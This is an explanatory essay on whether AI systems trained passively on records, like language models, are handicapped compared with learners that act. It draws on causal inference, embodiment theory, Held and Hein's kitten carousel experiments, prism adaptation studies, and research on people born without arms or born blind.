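# Learning without acting: whether AI systems trained on restricted data or without interaction are handicapped

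## What the question is and why people disagree about it

Most large AI systems learn from records that people made, such as books, web pages, photographs and video, while people and animals learn in large part by doing things and noticing what follows. Researchers in machine learning, neuroscience and philosophy disagree about whether a learner that only studies records ends up handicapped, and if so how badly. Large language models have made the question practical. These programs learn to predict how a text continues by training on enormous amounts of text, without seeing, touching or moving anything.

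A language model whose training text includes everything ever written about riding a bicycle can correctly explain why a rider steers briefly left in order to lean right. A seven-year-old who has been riding for a week can ride without knowing that she does this. The child differs from the model in many ways at once. She has eyes and a sense of balance, she chose her own movements, and she was born with a brain that evolution shaped for moving about. If the model failed to control a bicycle-riding robot, we could not tell from this comparison which of these differences was responsible, or whether riding teaches something that reading cannot.

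### Four restrictions, and two times at which a learner can act

The bicycle example mixes four restrictions. The first is the amount of data, and the child has much less of it than the model. The second is the kind of data, since text leaves out the view over the handlebars and the feeling of tipping. The Decoder reports that researchers at Meta FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, and New York University call text a "lossy compression of reality" and say that good text is running out, so developers who rely on it face both restrictions. The third is a gap in subject or date. If a developer filters out a topic or stops collecting data in a certain year, the model may have plenty of text about bicycles but none about electric ones. The fourth is having no chance to act, so that nothing the learner does affects what it sees next.

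Training can limit the kind of data a learner gets, the amount of data, or the learner's ability to act, and each limit can occur without the others. Film from a camera on the handlebars gives a learner a new kind of data but no chance to act. A child who has ridden a bicycle for ten minutes has acted, but has little data. A program in a simulator can practice on a virtual bicycle a million times without receiving any text about cycling. "Restricted training" covers all these limits. "Passive training" refers only to the last, and means learning from a record that the learner's choices did not influence. In interactive training, the learner's actions help to produce the data.

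A system that cannot act during training may still be able to act in use. Someone who has only read about cycling has had passive training, but once she gets on a bicycle she can wobble, correct and try again. A language model trained only on text but given a web browser is in a similar position. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue that a system could, in principle, learn to be a scientist from a textbook of past experiments and then carry out new ones. If the records show an expert who first tests every variable and then uses the results to reach a goal, a learner can copy the procedure, and following it in a new setting will reveal causal facts that were not in the training data. Their argument requires that the learner can act in use, but not that it acted in training.

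It also depends on what the records are records of. Imagine an island where the needle of a barometer stands low on one day in five. Storms follow 80 per cent of those days and 10 per cent of the rest. A log of needle and weather shows a strong association, and it cannot show whether the needle brings the storms or air pressure drives both. An islander who pushes the needle down by hand on randomly chosen days finds out. Storms follow 24 per cent of those days, which is simply the island's average. In the notation of causal inference:

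P(storm | needle low) = 0.80, but P(storm | do(needle low)) = 0.24.

The "do" marks an intervention: setting a variable oneself and observing what follows. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this mathematics, concluded that a system which only optimises some property of observed data cannot get beyond association, however sophisticated it is. Lampinen and colleagues answer that passive data need not be observational. If the islander's log contains the entry "pushed the needle down, fine weather all day", a reader who has never touched a barometer can learn the result of the experiment. The internet contains many such entries, in scientific articles and in programmers' accounts of debugging, often with an explanation attached.

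The reader is still worse off than the islander in two ways. She cannot run the experiment that would settle her doubt, and she relies on the log to mark which readings came from someone moving the needle by hand. Without those marks, the experimental days only add noise to the statistics.

### What the basic terms mean

Pretraining is the first and largest stage in the training of a language model. The model receives existing text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that came next. Over the whole collection of text, training minimises the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. The model's predictions do not affect what text it receives next.

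Behaviour cloning uses nearly the same method to learn actions. The data show what an expert did in each situation, and training raises the probability of the expert's action. Its best-known weakness is that the data contain few mistakes, because experts seldom make them. For example, recordings of good cyclists rarely show a bicycle leaning at forty degrees, so a model trained on them learns little about what to do in that position. Lampinen and colleagues concede that learning from purely positive examples is hard unless something corrects the learner when it strays.

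In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) contrast this with supervised learning, where people supply both the data and the correct answers. A reinforcement learner gathers its own data and can judge a course of action by its delayed effects as well as its immediate ones. If a car turns smoothly but ends up in a ditch ten seconds later as a result, the learner can count that against the turn. The designers still decide what earns reward, and for chatbots they commonly use human feedback. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that human judgements are used to train a reward function, which then scores the outputs the model learns from, in place of people.

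A world model is an internal representation that lets a system predict how its surroundings will change, including in response to actions. It is usually formalized as two probabilities: that of the next hidden state of the world given the current state and an action, p(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ), and that of what the system senses in a given state, p(xₜ | zₜ). The dispute over passive training concerns the action term aₜ, because a learner that has never acted must work out the effects of actions from what others did.

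Grounding is a connection between symbols and the things they stand for that does not depend only on other symbols. A dictionary in an unknown language lacks it, because each entry explains words only with more words from that language. Philosophers call this the symbol grounding problem. Embodiment means having a body whose movements change what one senses. Different authors define these terms differently, and some of the disagreement is only about definitions.

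### Three positions

Giovanni Pezzulo, a cognitive scientist in Rome, and various co-authors hold that understanding grows out of controlling a body. In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024) begin by noting that brains and generative AI systems both build models that predict incoming data. But an organism's model must also capture and control how its own movements affect its senses. The animal can therefore keep testing its best model by intervening on the world, which they say provides a grounding essential to genuine understanding.

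Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, also argue that the order of learning matters. A child handles and breaks things before anyone teaches her the word "fragile", so the word attaches to something she already knows from experience. Engineers who build robots on top of language models reverse this order, adding vision and movement to a system that first learned from text. Pezzulo and colleagues cite evidence from the brain. Cells in the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex track where an animal is. Part of this system seems to be organised before the animal has explored anything, and movement then calibrates it. The same regions respond when rats change the pitch of a sound, and they show a similar pattern of activity when people compare fictional characters by competence and popularity. On this reading,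 abstract thought reuses the brain's systems for navigation.

That is respectable evidence about the route animals took, but it cannot rule out other routes. Pezzulo and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether mostly passive training will ever run into fundamental limits, and that active and passive learners may arrive at similar representations of some domains, such as space. Their definition of "grounded" also calls for some caution, because they reserve the word for knowledge that comes from continuous lived interaction. By that definition, a passively trained system's knowledge is not grounded, whatever the system can do.

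Rafiee and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, defend a related position from philosophy and cognitive science, the enactive view. Enactive theorists treat perceiving as a skill. For them, seeing means having mastered how what you see changes as you move your eyes, head and body, so a learner that does not move cannot acquire the skill. Rafiee and Sutton borrow an example from Goddu, Noë and Thompson. A system that has watched many traffic lights can predict green, yellow, red, but it has learned nothing that would help when the light breaks or someone has to stop the traffic. They call this a difference of kind, not of accuracy. The example works well against a program that has seen only working traffic lights, but it is weaker against a language model, whose training text includes highway codes, repair manuals and many stories about broken lights.

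A second camp holds that intelligence requires interaction but not a body. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) define intelligence by four properties: motivation, prediction, an understanding of causality, and learning from experience. They argue that prediction needs no grounding, citing the fluency of language models as proof, but that the other three properties do. Motivation requires some states to count as better than others, and a pattern of symbols does not rank anything. Causal understanding requires a loop of acting and perceiving, through which the agent discovers what each of its actions changes. Learning from experience requires both values and feedback. As an example of how this could work without a physical body, they imagine a language model on a server that writes its own tools, looks for paid work on the internet and finds out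 which kinds of work pay.

Much here depends on how intelligence is defined. If the definition includes learning from experience, then intelligence requires experience, and Ma and Narayanan say that other definitions could lead to other conclusions. Their claim about causality doesn't just follow from the definition, because they hold that a program without interaction could not generalise beyond its training. But they do not say whether the program must interact during training or whether interacting during use is enough. If it is enough, Lampinen and colleagues agree with them. Otherwise the two papers contradict each other, and an experiment can decide between them.

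The first two camps disagree about less than the titles of their papers suggest. Ma and Narayanan use "embodiment" to mean a presence in physical space. *A call for embodied AI* (2024) applies the term to anything that perceives, acts on and learns from its environment, and gives a network router as an example. Rafiee and Sutton end by asking whether a software agent with tools has a body in the relevant sense. Under the wider definition, Ma and Narayanan's internet agent is embodied, and the two camps have little left to argue about except physical skills.

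The third position is that a system can learn far more from the record. *Generative Emergent Communication* (Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the private world model that an agent builds through its own senses and movements from a structured body of knowledge about the world that belongs to no agent in particular. A language model seems to have the second without ever having had the first. The paper explains this by arguing that people did the acting on the model's behalf. Millions of embodied speakers built private models, communicated with each other and, over generations, encoded what their models had in common into language. By decoding that language, a language model acquires a statistical approximation of what the paper calls a collective world model. Sutskever had claimed more bluntly, in the interview with Patel, that predicting the next token well means understanding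 the reality that produced it. He may no longer be as optimistic as he was then. The commentary *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* interprets his later remarks as undermining the case that language models will scale up to general, human-level intelligence.

The collective hypothesis does not by itself settle how good the approximation is. Taniguchi and colleagues report that language models form internal representations of space and time, but also that they are unreliable when other researchers use them to simulate the world. The approximation most obviously misses what people never put into words, such as how to balance on a bicycle. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. The psychologists Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik, whose view Programmable Mutter's *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* summarises,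 group language models with writing, print and libraries. They expect such systems to be poor at useful innovation because the models have no direct contact with the world. They can accept that the knowledge in a language model came from people who acted, and still doubt that the model can add to it.

### What "handicapped" could mean

People who say that passive training handicaps a learner may be making any of three claims.

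The strongest claim is that the learner cannot do the task even in principle. This is true of the island log without the hand-set days, because two causal stories fit it equally well and another thousand years of the same entries would not separate them. Such a claim needs an argument about what the data can contain. Failed systems do not establish it, since a bigger system might succeed, but a single success refutes it for that task.

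A milder claim is that the learner is able but needs more data. Ma and Narayanan make this claim about physical intuition. They point to systems that have learned about gravity from images alone, but concede that learning this way is extremely inefficient and that having a body may be the only practical way to do it. The test is to increase the data and see whether the gap closes, and how much data that takes. If it takes too much, an engineer with a fixed budget can't close the gap in practice, even though the learner could close it in principle.

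Or the learner may do as well as an interactive learner in familiar situations but fail when something changes, like the predictor of traffic lights faced with a broken one. Ordinary test scores don't show this weakness, because the test questions usually resemble the training data. To detect it, an experimenter has to change the situation deliberately and know the training data well enough to be sure that the changed situation is new.

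That last requirement rules out the most capable systems as clean evidence. Developers pretrain the leading models of 2026 passively, then train them further by letting them act and rewarding the results, so a success could come from either stage. Pezzulo and colleagues describe the same sequence in AI for robots, where the interactive stage is typically much shorter than the passive one. Lampinen and colleagues avoided this problem by testing Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and no training beyond next-token prediction. Clean tests of passivity use systems like that, or much smaller ones for which researchers chose every training example. Other clean tests use animals and people who could watch without acting, or act without seeing, because of an experiment or a condition they were born with.

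## Kittens that saw the same scene but did not control their movement

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published an experiment in which two animals saw nearly the same things but only one controlled its movement. They raised kittens in the dark and then put them, two at a time, in a lighted carousel. The active kitten walked in a harness, while the passive kitten rode in a small gondola on the opposite side. A mechanical linkage passed the active kitten's movements to the gondola, so both kittens travelled the same way at the same time. The passive kitten could move its legs, but this had no effect on where it went.

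Ten pairs of kittens took part, eight in one group and two in another. Each pair spent 3 hours a day in the carousel and the rest of the time in darkness with their mothers and littermates, so the passive kittens could not practise guiding their movement by sight between sessions.

Held and Hein then ran three tests. They held each kitten with its forelegs free and lowered it towards the edge of a table to see whether it reached out its paws before touching the surface, as a kitten with normal experience does. They moved an object towards its face to see whether it blinked. They also put it on a bridge across a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a surface just beneath it on one side and a drop on the other. Every active kitten stepped off onto the shallow side all 12 times, which a kitten choosing at random would do in about one of every 4,000 sets of 12 trials. The passive kittens chose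 the two sides about equally often.

Later accounts often misstate how long the kittens spent in the carousel. *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo and colleagues, 2020), a review of Held's work, gives eight weeks at 3 hours a day, which would be 168 hours. The longest exposure in the original table is 126 hours, or six weeks, which only the two pairs in the smaller group reached. The passive kittens in those pairs still performed near chance.

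All three tests require a kitten to respond to what it sees with a movement. Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020), in *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, relay the resulting objection that the passive kittens may have had exactly the same visual experiences as the active ones and lacked only the link from what they saw to the commands that move the legs. If so, the carousel shows that watching does not teach kittens to guide their legs by sight, which is a much smaller finding than that watching does not teach them to perceive depth.

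### How long the handicap lasted

Held and Hein next gave the passive kittens of the larger group 48 hours of freedom in the light. After that the kittens behaved normally, so the carousel had delayed them without doing permanent damage. Those 48 hours are as long as 16 daily sessions, though a kitten may sleep through much of them. We can't tell from this recovery whether watching alone would eventually have been enough, because the kittens recovered while walking about. The two passive kittens that spent 126 hours in the carousel are better evidence, and they suggest that watching would not have been enough, at least within six weeks.

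The passive kittens may have learned something during their rides that helped them catch up. Simply Psychology's *Visual Cliff Experiment (Gibson & Walk, 1960)* reports that kittens raised in the dark until they were 27 days old showed no preference on the cliff at first, and took about a week in the light to match kittens raised normally. The passive kittens took two days, but the two studies differed in so many ways that the comparison is weak evidence.

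A later experiment suggests, by contrast, that riding set kittens back. Hein, Held and Gower (1970) first made kittens ride and then let them take the active role for a few hours a day. These kittens needed significantly more hours to learn to stretch out a leg towards an approaching surface than kittens that had always walked.

One possible reason is that the passive kittens learned in the gondola that moving their legs didn't change what they saw, and had to unlearn this once they were free. A passive kitten might paddle its legs while the scene stood still, or sit quietly while the scene moved. If kittens learn which of their movements change the view, this experience would mislead them. Bermejo and colleagues also conclude that an unsystematic relation between movement and sight is disruptive.

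The same problem affects a modern version of the carousel, which Froese and Ortiz-Garin describe. Two mice stood on trackballs in front of screens with their heads fixed in place, and one mouse's walking moved both trackballs and controlled both screens. The visual cortex of the mice without control did not develop normally. But those mice could still move their legs in ways that did not match what they saw, so either the lack of control or the mismatch could have caused the harm. A learner that makes no movements during training has no such mismatch to unlearn, and neither does the passive program in the later machine version of the experiment, whose data include the other program's actions.

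### One kitten with two histories

Hein, Held and Gower tested whether the gondola had simply made the kittens timid or sluggish. They let each kitten see through one eye while it walked and through the other while it rode. When the kitten later used the eye that had been open while it walked, it stretched out its legs towards a surface and avoided the deep side of the cliff. When it used the other eye, it did neither. The kitten had the same legs and temperament in both cases, so general timidity cannot explain the result. Boredom still could, because a kitten may pay less attention whenever it rides and so learn less through the eye that is open at the time.

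The learning was also surprisingly narrow, since what the kitten learned through one eye did not help when it used the other. Hein, Held and Gower found the same for reaching. Kittens that had seen their own paws through only one eye could reach accurately using that eye but not the other.

Hein later tried the opposite restriction, using kittens that could walk freely but could not move the eye they saw through. *Animal Preparations to Assess Neurophysiological Effects of Bio-Dynamic Environments* (1980), a progress report to the US Office of Naval Research, describes how he cut the nerves to the muscles of one eye and closed the other. Four kittens with permanent paralysis could not guide their movements by sight a month after the operation or a year later. In five others the nerves grew back. These kittens kept colliding with objects for 12 weeks. Eye movements appeared in the thirteenth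 week, and a week after that the kittens ran an obstacle course without a collision.

Kittens whose sight Hein had blurred with eye drops learned within a week, so blurred vision was not the cause. The operation itself did not prevent an eye from guiding movement either, since kittens that had learned to find their way by sight before it could still do so with the paralysed eye. Kittens therefore needed eye movements to learn the skill, but not to use it afterwards.

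Walking freely was therefore not enough, and moving the eye may not be either. In a preliminary study of two kittens, each with one eye, Hein left the eye's movements intact but cut the nerve that carries signals from its muscles back to the brain. The eye appeared to move normally, yet after two weeks in the light neither kitten could guide its behaviour by sight. Although the study had only two animals, the result suggests that movement matters because of the information it provides. A kitten that cannot sense where its eye is pointing cannot work out where an object is from where its image falls on the retina.

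### The same idea tested on people

Held thought the kittens were one case of a general rule that animals learn over time which sensory changes go with which commands from the brain to the muscles. He believed this process builds coordination in the young, maintains it, and repairs it in adults when something disturbs it.

Held and Hein (1958) had people look at their own hand through a prism that shifted everything they saw to one side, and mark where the corners of a square appeared to be. People learned to correct for the shift if they had moved the hand themselves, but not if an experimenter had moved it for them or if it had stayed still. Held and Bossom (1961) found the same difference between people who walked around wearing prisms and people whom an experimenter pushed in a wheelchair.

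Other laboratories had trouble repeating these results. Bermejo and colleagues list seven studies published between 1964 and 1979 that found no significant difference between active and passive movement, and two more in which people adapted without moving. Even in Held's own experiments, some passive participants adapted partly or fully.

The last of the seven studies shows how hard the failures are to interpret. In *Motor-sensory feedback and geometry of visual space* (1979), Gyr, Willey and Henry repeated part of an experiment by Held and Rekosh, in which people wore prisms that make straight lines look curved. The participants explored a scene of scattered spots, with no lines that could reveal the distortion. Held and Rekosh found that people who walked adapted much more than those whom an experimenter wheeled around. Gyr and colleagues found no such effect with either of the two prism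 orientations they tried. They pointed out that the original study used an orientation with little effect and placed demands on participants' attention, and asked for further experiments on both. They also suggested that psychologists might have to re-examine the evidence that movement shapes perception at all.

Someone who looks at her hand through a prism sees it in one place and feels it in another, and this conflict is the same whoever moves the hand. The critics argued that the conflict alone may be enough for her to correct the error, which would explain the results of the hand experiments. By the late 1970s, most researchers in the field had concluded that moving oneself makes adaptation easier but is not essential.

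This counts against Held's general rule. It matters less for the kitten result, because an adult wearing prisms is adjusting a skill she has had for decades, while the kittens were learning one for the first time.

Froese and Ortiz-Garin ran a stricter comparison on 35 pairs of blindfolded adults. Each person held a device that converts the distance to an object into vibration, and a wooden bar connected the two devices. One person slid the bar back and forth while the other rested a hand on it and let it move. Both then judged which of two objects was wider, one 5 centimetres wide and the other 8. Because both hands moved the same way and felt the same vibrations, this design avoids the mismatch that undermines the carousel and the mouse experiment. There was no evidence that controlling the movement improved perception. However, several participants said afterwards that they had used strategies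 that did not involve perceiving space, so the task may not have tested what it was meant to.

### Toy cars and a go-cart

Richard Walk, who had helped to devise the visual cliff, suspected that the passive kittens in Held and Hein's 1963 experiment had not been paying attention. Walk, Shepherd and Miller (1988) therefore tested kittens that could not walk but had something to interest them. Some sat in a stationary cart and watched toy cars race round a track. Others sat in a go-cart that moved when they lifted their heads and closed a switch. Both groups could tell deep from shallow on the visual cliff, but kittens that had a similar amount of light and nothing special to hold their attention could not. Walk and colleagues concluded that self-produced movement was not the important factor and that Held and Hein's passive kittens had probably lacked attention.

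The go-cart kittens are weak evidence for that conclusion. They could not use their legs, but they decided when the cart moved, and the scene changed as it moved, so they were interacting with the scene through a switch. Kittens that had only driven a cart could still choose the safe side of a visual cliff on foot, which shows that the control need not come from the limbs a kitten will later use. This counts against an inference Held and Mikaelian (1964) drew from a prism study, in which adults who walked adapted but adults who drove their own wheelchairs did not. Held and Mikaelian inferred that the feedback has to come from the particular kind of movement a person is relearning.

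The toy-car kittens are more of a challenge to Held, because nothing they did affected the cars. But they could turn their heads and eyes, and Bermejo and colleagues point out that the kittens did so very often. When an animal moves its head, near objects shift relative to far ones, which provides good information about depth. Interest and head movement are hard to separate here, because a kitten with something to watch turns to follow it, and a kitten unable to turn would probably lose interest.

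Hein's kittens with paralysed eyes walked about in a lighted laboratory for a year but never learned to guide themselves by sight, which attention alone does not explain. Nor does walking alone explain the result with the toy-car kittens. Both results would fit if a kitten needs some control over what it sees, perhaps only by moving its eyes and head, and a reason to use that control. Testing this would require giving kittens something absorbing to watch while keeping their heads and eyes still.

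*The role of locomotion in psychological development* reviews similar evidence in human infants. Experiments that varied how much experience babies had of moving themselves show that this experience can make them wary of heights. This seems to be partly because babies learn to use the way the scene streams past at the edges of their vision. The experiments don't rule out other causes of this wariness.

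### Helpful, necessary or part of learning

Bermejo and colleagues distinguish three things psychologists can mean when they say that action matters for perception. Action is contextual if it helps learning but isn't required, enabling if learning cannot happen without it, and constitutive if acting is part of learning to perceive itself, as moving one's feet is part of dancing. The psychologist James Gibson held the contextual view, while his wife Eleanor Gibson, also a psychologist, thought action was necessary. Many enactive theorists go further and accept the constitutive view.

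The results from the toy-car and go-cart kittens favour the contextual view if "action" means walking, but those from Hein's kittens favour the enabling view if it includes small eye movements. The constitutive view is much harder to test. If kittens that cannot act fail to learn, that fits the enabling view just as well. If they do learn, defenders of the constitutive view can point to some other activity the kittens were engaged in. Bermejo and colleagues count shifting one's attention as activity, and by that standard the toy-car kittens were active even before they turned their heads. Almost any animal awake enough to learn would also be active by that standard, so little could count as evidence against the view.

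Bermejo and colleagues do have good reason to be cautious about the word "passive". In one of their experiments, an experimenter moved blindfolded people's arms in a sling towards a sound. One participant said afterwards that she had been practically asleep, and another that he had followed every movement closely, but the experimenters generally could not detect such differences by watching. Bermejo and colleagues suggest asking separately who starts a movement, who controls it and who monitors it. For example, the go-cart kittens started their own journeys, while the toy-car kittens did not travel but chose where to look.

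## People born blind or without arms, and what evolution supplies

Researchers cannot raise children the way Held and Hein raised kittens, but they can study people born without arms, without sight or with a face that does not move. Unlike kittens, these people can tell an experimenter what they understand. If recognising a wave required having waved, or understanding yellow required having seen it, they should struggle with questions that others find easy.

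Neuroscientists have a theory of why people born without arms might struggle to understand what others do with theirs. When you watch someone wave, the parts of your brain that would control your own wave become active. Giacomo Rizzolatti and colleagues studied cells in monkeys, known as mirror neurons, that respond both when the animal acts and when it sees the same action. They proposed that we immediately understand what other people are doing by silently imitating them, which psychologists call motor simulation. Someone who has never had arms has no arm movements of their own to draw on when imitating others.

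### Judging hands without having had them

In one test of the theory, people sit still, look at a picture of a hand turned to some angle, and say whether it is a left or right hand. They answer slowly when the picture shows a position that would be awkward for their own hand. For years psychologists took this as a sign that people solve the task by imagining their own hand moving into position.

Vannuscorps, Pillon and Andres (2012), in *Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task*, gave the task to seven men with arms and one man, DC, who was born with no left arm and only a short piece of upper arm on the right, with two fingers attached. DC had never worn a prosthesis or felt a phantom limb. By contrast, an earlier participant born without arms had reported vivid, moving phantom hands, so her brain might have represented hands in some way.

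DC judged 97 per cent of the hands correctly and the other men 91 per cent, at about the same speed. Like them, he was slower when the hand was in an awkward position. When the drawing showed a hand from the thumb side, for example, everyone, including DC, who has no hands, was slowest on right hands turned 150 degrees clockwise and left hands turned 210 degrees, which are very hard positions for a real hand to reach. Vannuscorps and colleagues concluded that the effect can come from vision, because people's visual knowledge of bodies includes how bodies can move.

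DC could do the task without hands, but one case cannot show that people without hands usually do it as well as people with hands. Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues (2020) came to a different conclusion in *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements*, after comparing 17 people born with one hand, 16 who had lost a hand and 21 with two hands. The groups did not differ in overall accuracy, but the people born with one hand made more errors on pictures of the hand they had than on pictures of the hand they lacked.

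A bias in guessing probably explains this counterintuitive result. When these participants were unsure, they tended to answer that the picture showed their missing hand. They could tell left from right hands as well as anyone else. On difficult postures they were slower than the amputees, and slower than the other two groups combined, but not significantly slower than the two-handed people alone. So the handicap was small, and the guessing bias accounted for part of it.

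The amputees provide better evidence that movement matters. Many amputees feel that they can still move the missing hand, and Maimon-Mor and colleagues timed 15 of them as they touched each phantom finger to the phantom thumb. Those who did this faster also judged the pictures faster (a rank correlation of 0.70), whereas the age at which they lost the hand made no detectable difference. Nobody can see a phantom hand, so practice at looking at it cannot explain the correlation. With only 15 people, other causes remain possible, but the correlation held after the researchers allowed for how fast each person tapped with the real hand. People who can control a hand, even a phantom one, seem to use that ability for this task, although DC could do the task without it.

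### Recognising what other people are doing

*Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2023) compared eight people born without normal arms with 27 people born with them. In one experiment, an actress mimed 20 actions, such as playing a guitar or cutting with scissors. Participants first saw a third of a second of each clip, then progressively longer versions. The two groups needed to see about the same amount of a clip to name the action.

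The researchers then reduced an actor to 12 dots of light that marked his main joints. The seven participants who had legs typically named 10 of the 20 arm actions, while the comparison group, who had arms, named 14. On 20 other actions, such as walking backwards, the seven typically named 18 and the comparison group 17. The eighth participant, who had neither arms nor legs, did worse than the comparison group on both kinds of action. When an actor mimed the same arm actions in full view, all eight participants named all or nearly all of them, so they knew the arm actions and had trouble only when they saw them as dots.

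This result overturned part of the researchers' earlier conclusion. In a previous study of five people, two did slightly better on arm actions than on other actions, relative to the comparison group, and Vannuscorps and Caramazza inferred that vision is enough even when the picture is extremely poor. They changed their minds after a reanalysis and tests of three more participants. They now suggest that silently imitating a brief movement keeps it in mind long enough to identify it, much as someone might repeat an unclear phrase under her breath. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, a review by Ostarek and Bottini (2021), cites a study that fits this suggestion, in which people born without hands had worse short-term memory for actions.

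The eight participants differed more than the phrase "born without arms" implies. Four had no hands, but one had normally working hands attached just below her shoulders. Dots of light are also unusual to look at, and it is not yet clear how often the same difficulty arises in a dark street or a crowd.

People with Moebius syndrome, a rare condition that paralyses the face from birth, provide similar evidence. Vannuscorps, Andres and Caramazza (2020), in *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation*, gave 11 people with the syndrome and 25 without it five difficult tests of recognising expressions. Two of the 11, who could make only slight movements of the mouth and eyelids, met the standard for normal performance on all five tests and mixed up the same expressions as everyone else. If recognising expressions efficiently required imitating them, nobody with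 the syndrome should have passed all five tests.

The nine who failed at least one test are weak evidence for the theory, because the syndrome often also affects eyesight and the standard was strict. Roughly one healthy person in five would fall below it on any given test, so if the five tests were unrelated, only about a third of healthy people would pass them all.

People born without arms have watched other people's arms all their lives but have never moved their own, so they are passive learners about arms. They recognise ordinary arm actions as well as other people do, but they do worse than others in difficult conditions. An experimenter who had tested them only with clear film would have concluded that watching can fully replace doing.

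### What people born blind know about colour

Ostarek and Bottini argue that people born without arms are not the best test of whether understanding depends on experience, because someone who cannot perform an action can still see it. Colour is a stricter test, since only the eyes can detect it. The philosopher John Locke wrote in 1690 of a blind man who thought scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. Many people have since assumed that a blind person could memorise that marigolds are yellow but would have no deeper understanding of colour.

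Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* and found that blind and sighted people understand colour in much the same way. The US National Eye Institute (2021) reports that people born blind know that two bananas are likely to have the same colour, and why, and that two cars may well differ. They can apply this understanding to objects that are new to them, as Barratt explains in a digest for the British Psychological Society, so they have more than a list of memorised facts. In other research, some blind people's judgements of which colours are alike produced the same colour wheel as sighted people's.

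Blind and sighted adults also give almost identical ratings when asked how similar words for seeing, such as "sparkle" and "glimpse," are in meaning. Ostarek and Bottini point out that these ratings may not require any knowledge of light. Words for light differ mostly in how intense or steady the light is, and sounds can differ in the same ways, so a blind person could understand "flicker" through hearing.

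Blind children do seem to take longer to learn visual words. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (Campbell, Davis and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 blind children with 72 sighted children who had vocabularies of the same size. The blind children were about nine months older on average, because most had started to talk later. Parents reported which words their children said. The odds of saying highly visual words such as "blue" and "see" were an estimated seven times as high for sighted children, which does not mean that they said seven times as many. The groups did not differ on words for sounds or on abstract words such as "pretend". The study measured only what children said, so some of the blind children may have understood "blue" but had little use for it.

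### Where blind people's knowledge differs, and how much comes from language

Blind and sighted adults still differ, mostly in the details of what they know. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that both groups judge elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judge bears to be larger than cows. In one study, most blind people could name the colours of fruit and vegetables but did not use colour to group them. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025) reports that blind and sighted people share a great deal of knowledge and differ most over animals, for which blind people listed fewer features that the senses can detect.

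Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, used such differences to investigate where the knowledge comes from. Blind people's answers matched those of sighted people well on size, shape and skin texture and worst on colour. If blind people relied mainly on descriptions, they should know more about colour than about shape, because an animal's colour is easy to put into words ("crows are black") and its shape is much harder to describe. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly work out what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is, for example that a crow has feathers because it is a bird.

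That argument assumes that sighted people mention the colours of animals. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, replied that ordinary speech is a poor source of this information because speakers seldom mention what their listeners can see. *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words* (Anceresi, Gatti and colleagues, 2024) describes a second reply, in which Lewis and colleagues used a program that represents each word by the words that appear near it in a large collection of text. Distances between the animals' names in this program predicted the judgements of both blind and sighted people. They predicted judgements of shape better than judgements of colour, which they predicted only in blind people.

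The program has no explicit procedure for inferring that something has feathers because it is a bird, so patterns in text must contain some information about shape even when no sentence describes it. But this does not show that blind people use those patterns instead of inference, since they could use both. Someone who infers that crows have feathers must first have learned, probably from talk, that crows are birds.

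Anceresi and colleagues looked for signs that blind people depend more on language than sighted people do. They reanalysed an experiment in which 21 blind and 21 sighted Italians heard a sound and decided whether it was a real word. Both groups were faster when a word had many close neighbours in the text-based map. The effect was stronger in the blind group, though the difference only just reached statistical significance. Brain scans also suggest that blind people depend more on language. When sighted people think about colours, activity in part of the visual cortex reflects which colours are alike, while in blind people this information appears in regions associated with language.

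Language seems to convey some associations only partly. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that blind people think of red as heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do.

Blind people can learn the size and shape of many things by touch as well as through language. Dutriaux and Bottini (2025), in *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals*, tested whether touch also gives blind people part of the meaning of verbs such as "see". They asked 25 blind and 25 sighted people to memorise phrases such as "to see a guitar", sometimes with their hands behind their backs. In both groups, this posture made phrases about handling objects harder to remember. Dutriaux and Bottini expected it to make phrases about seeing harder for the blind group to remember too. It affected those phrases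 only in the blind group, but made them easier to remember. Blind people may well connect seeing with their hands, but this result contradicts the researchers' account of how they do so.

### These people still act, and they have human brains

Everyone in these studies spent a lifetime acting. DC could walk about, turn his head and ask questions, and he had a master's degree in psychology. Blind people handle objects, and they can ask a friend what colour a shirt is and be corrected when they get it wrong. They also steer some of the conversations they learn from. The studies therefore show that people can compensate for missing sight or arms, but not whether they could learn without acting at all.

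People born without arms come closest to a test of passivity, because they could not learn from their own actions how it feels to move an arm. But a person who picks up a cup with her foot has learned about reaching and grasping, and she may use that knowledge when she watches a hand. Vannuscorps and Caramazza think it unlikely that people without arms compensate by developing unusually good vision, because these people use the same brain network as everyone else and perform the tasks in a very similar way.

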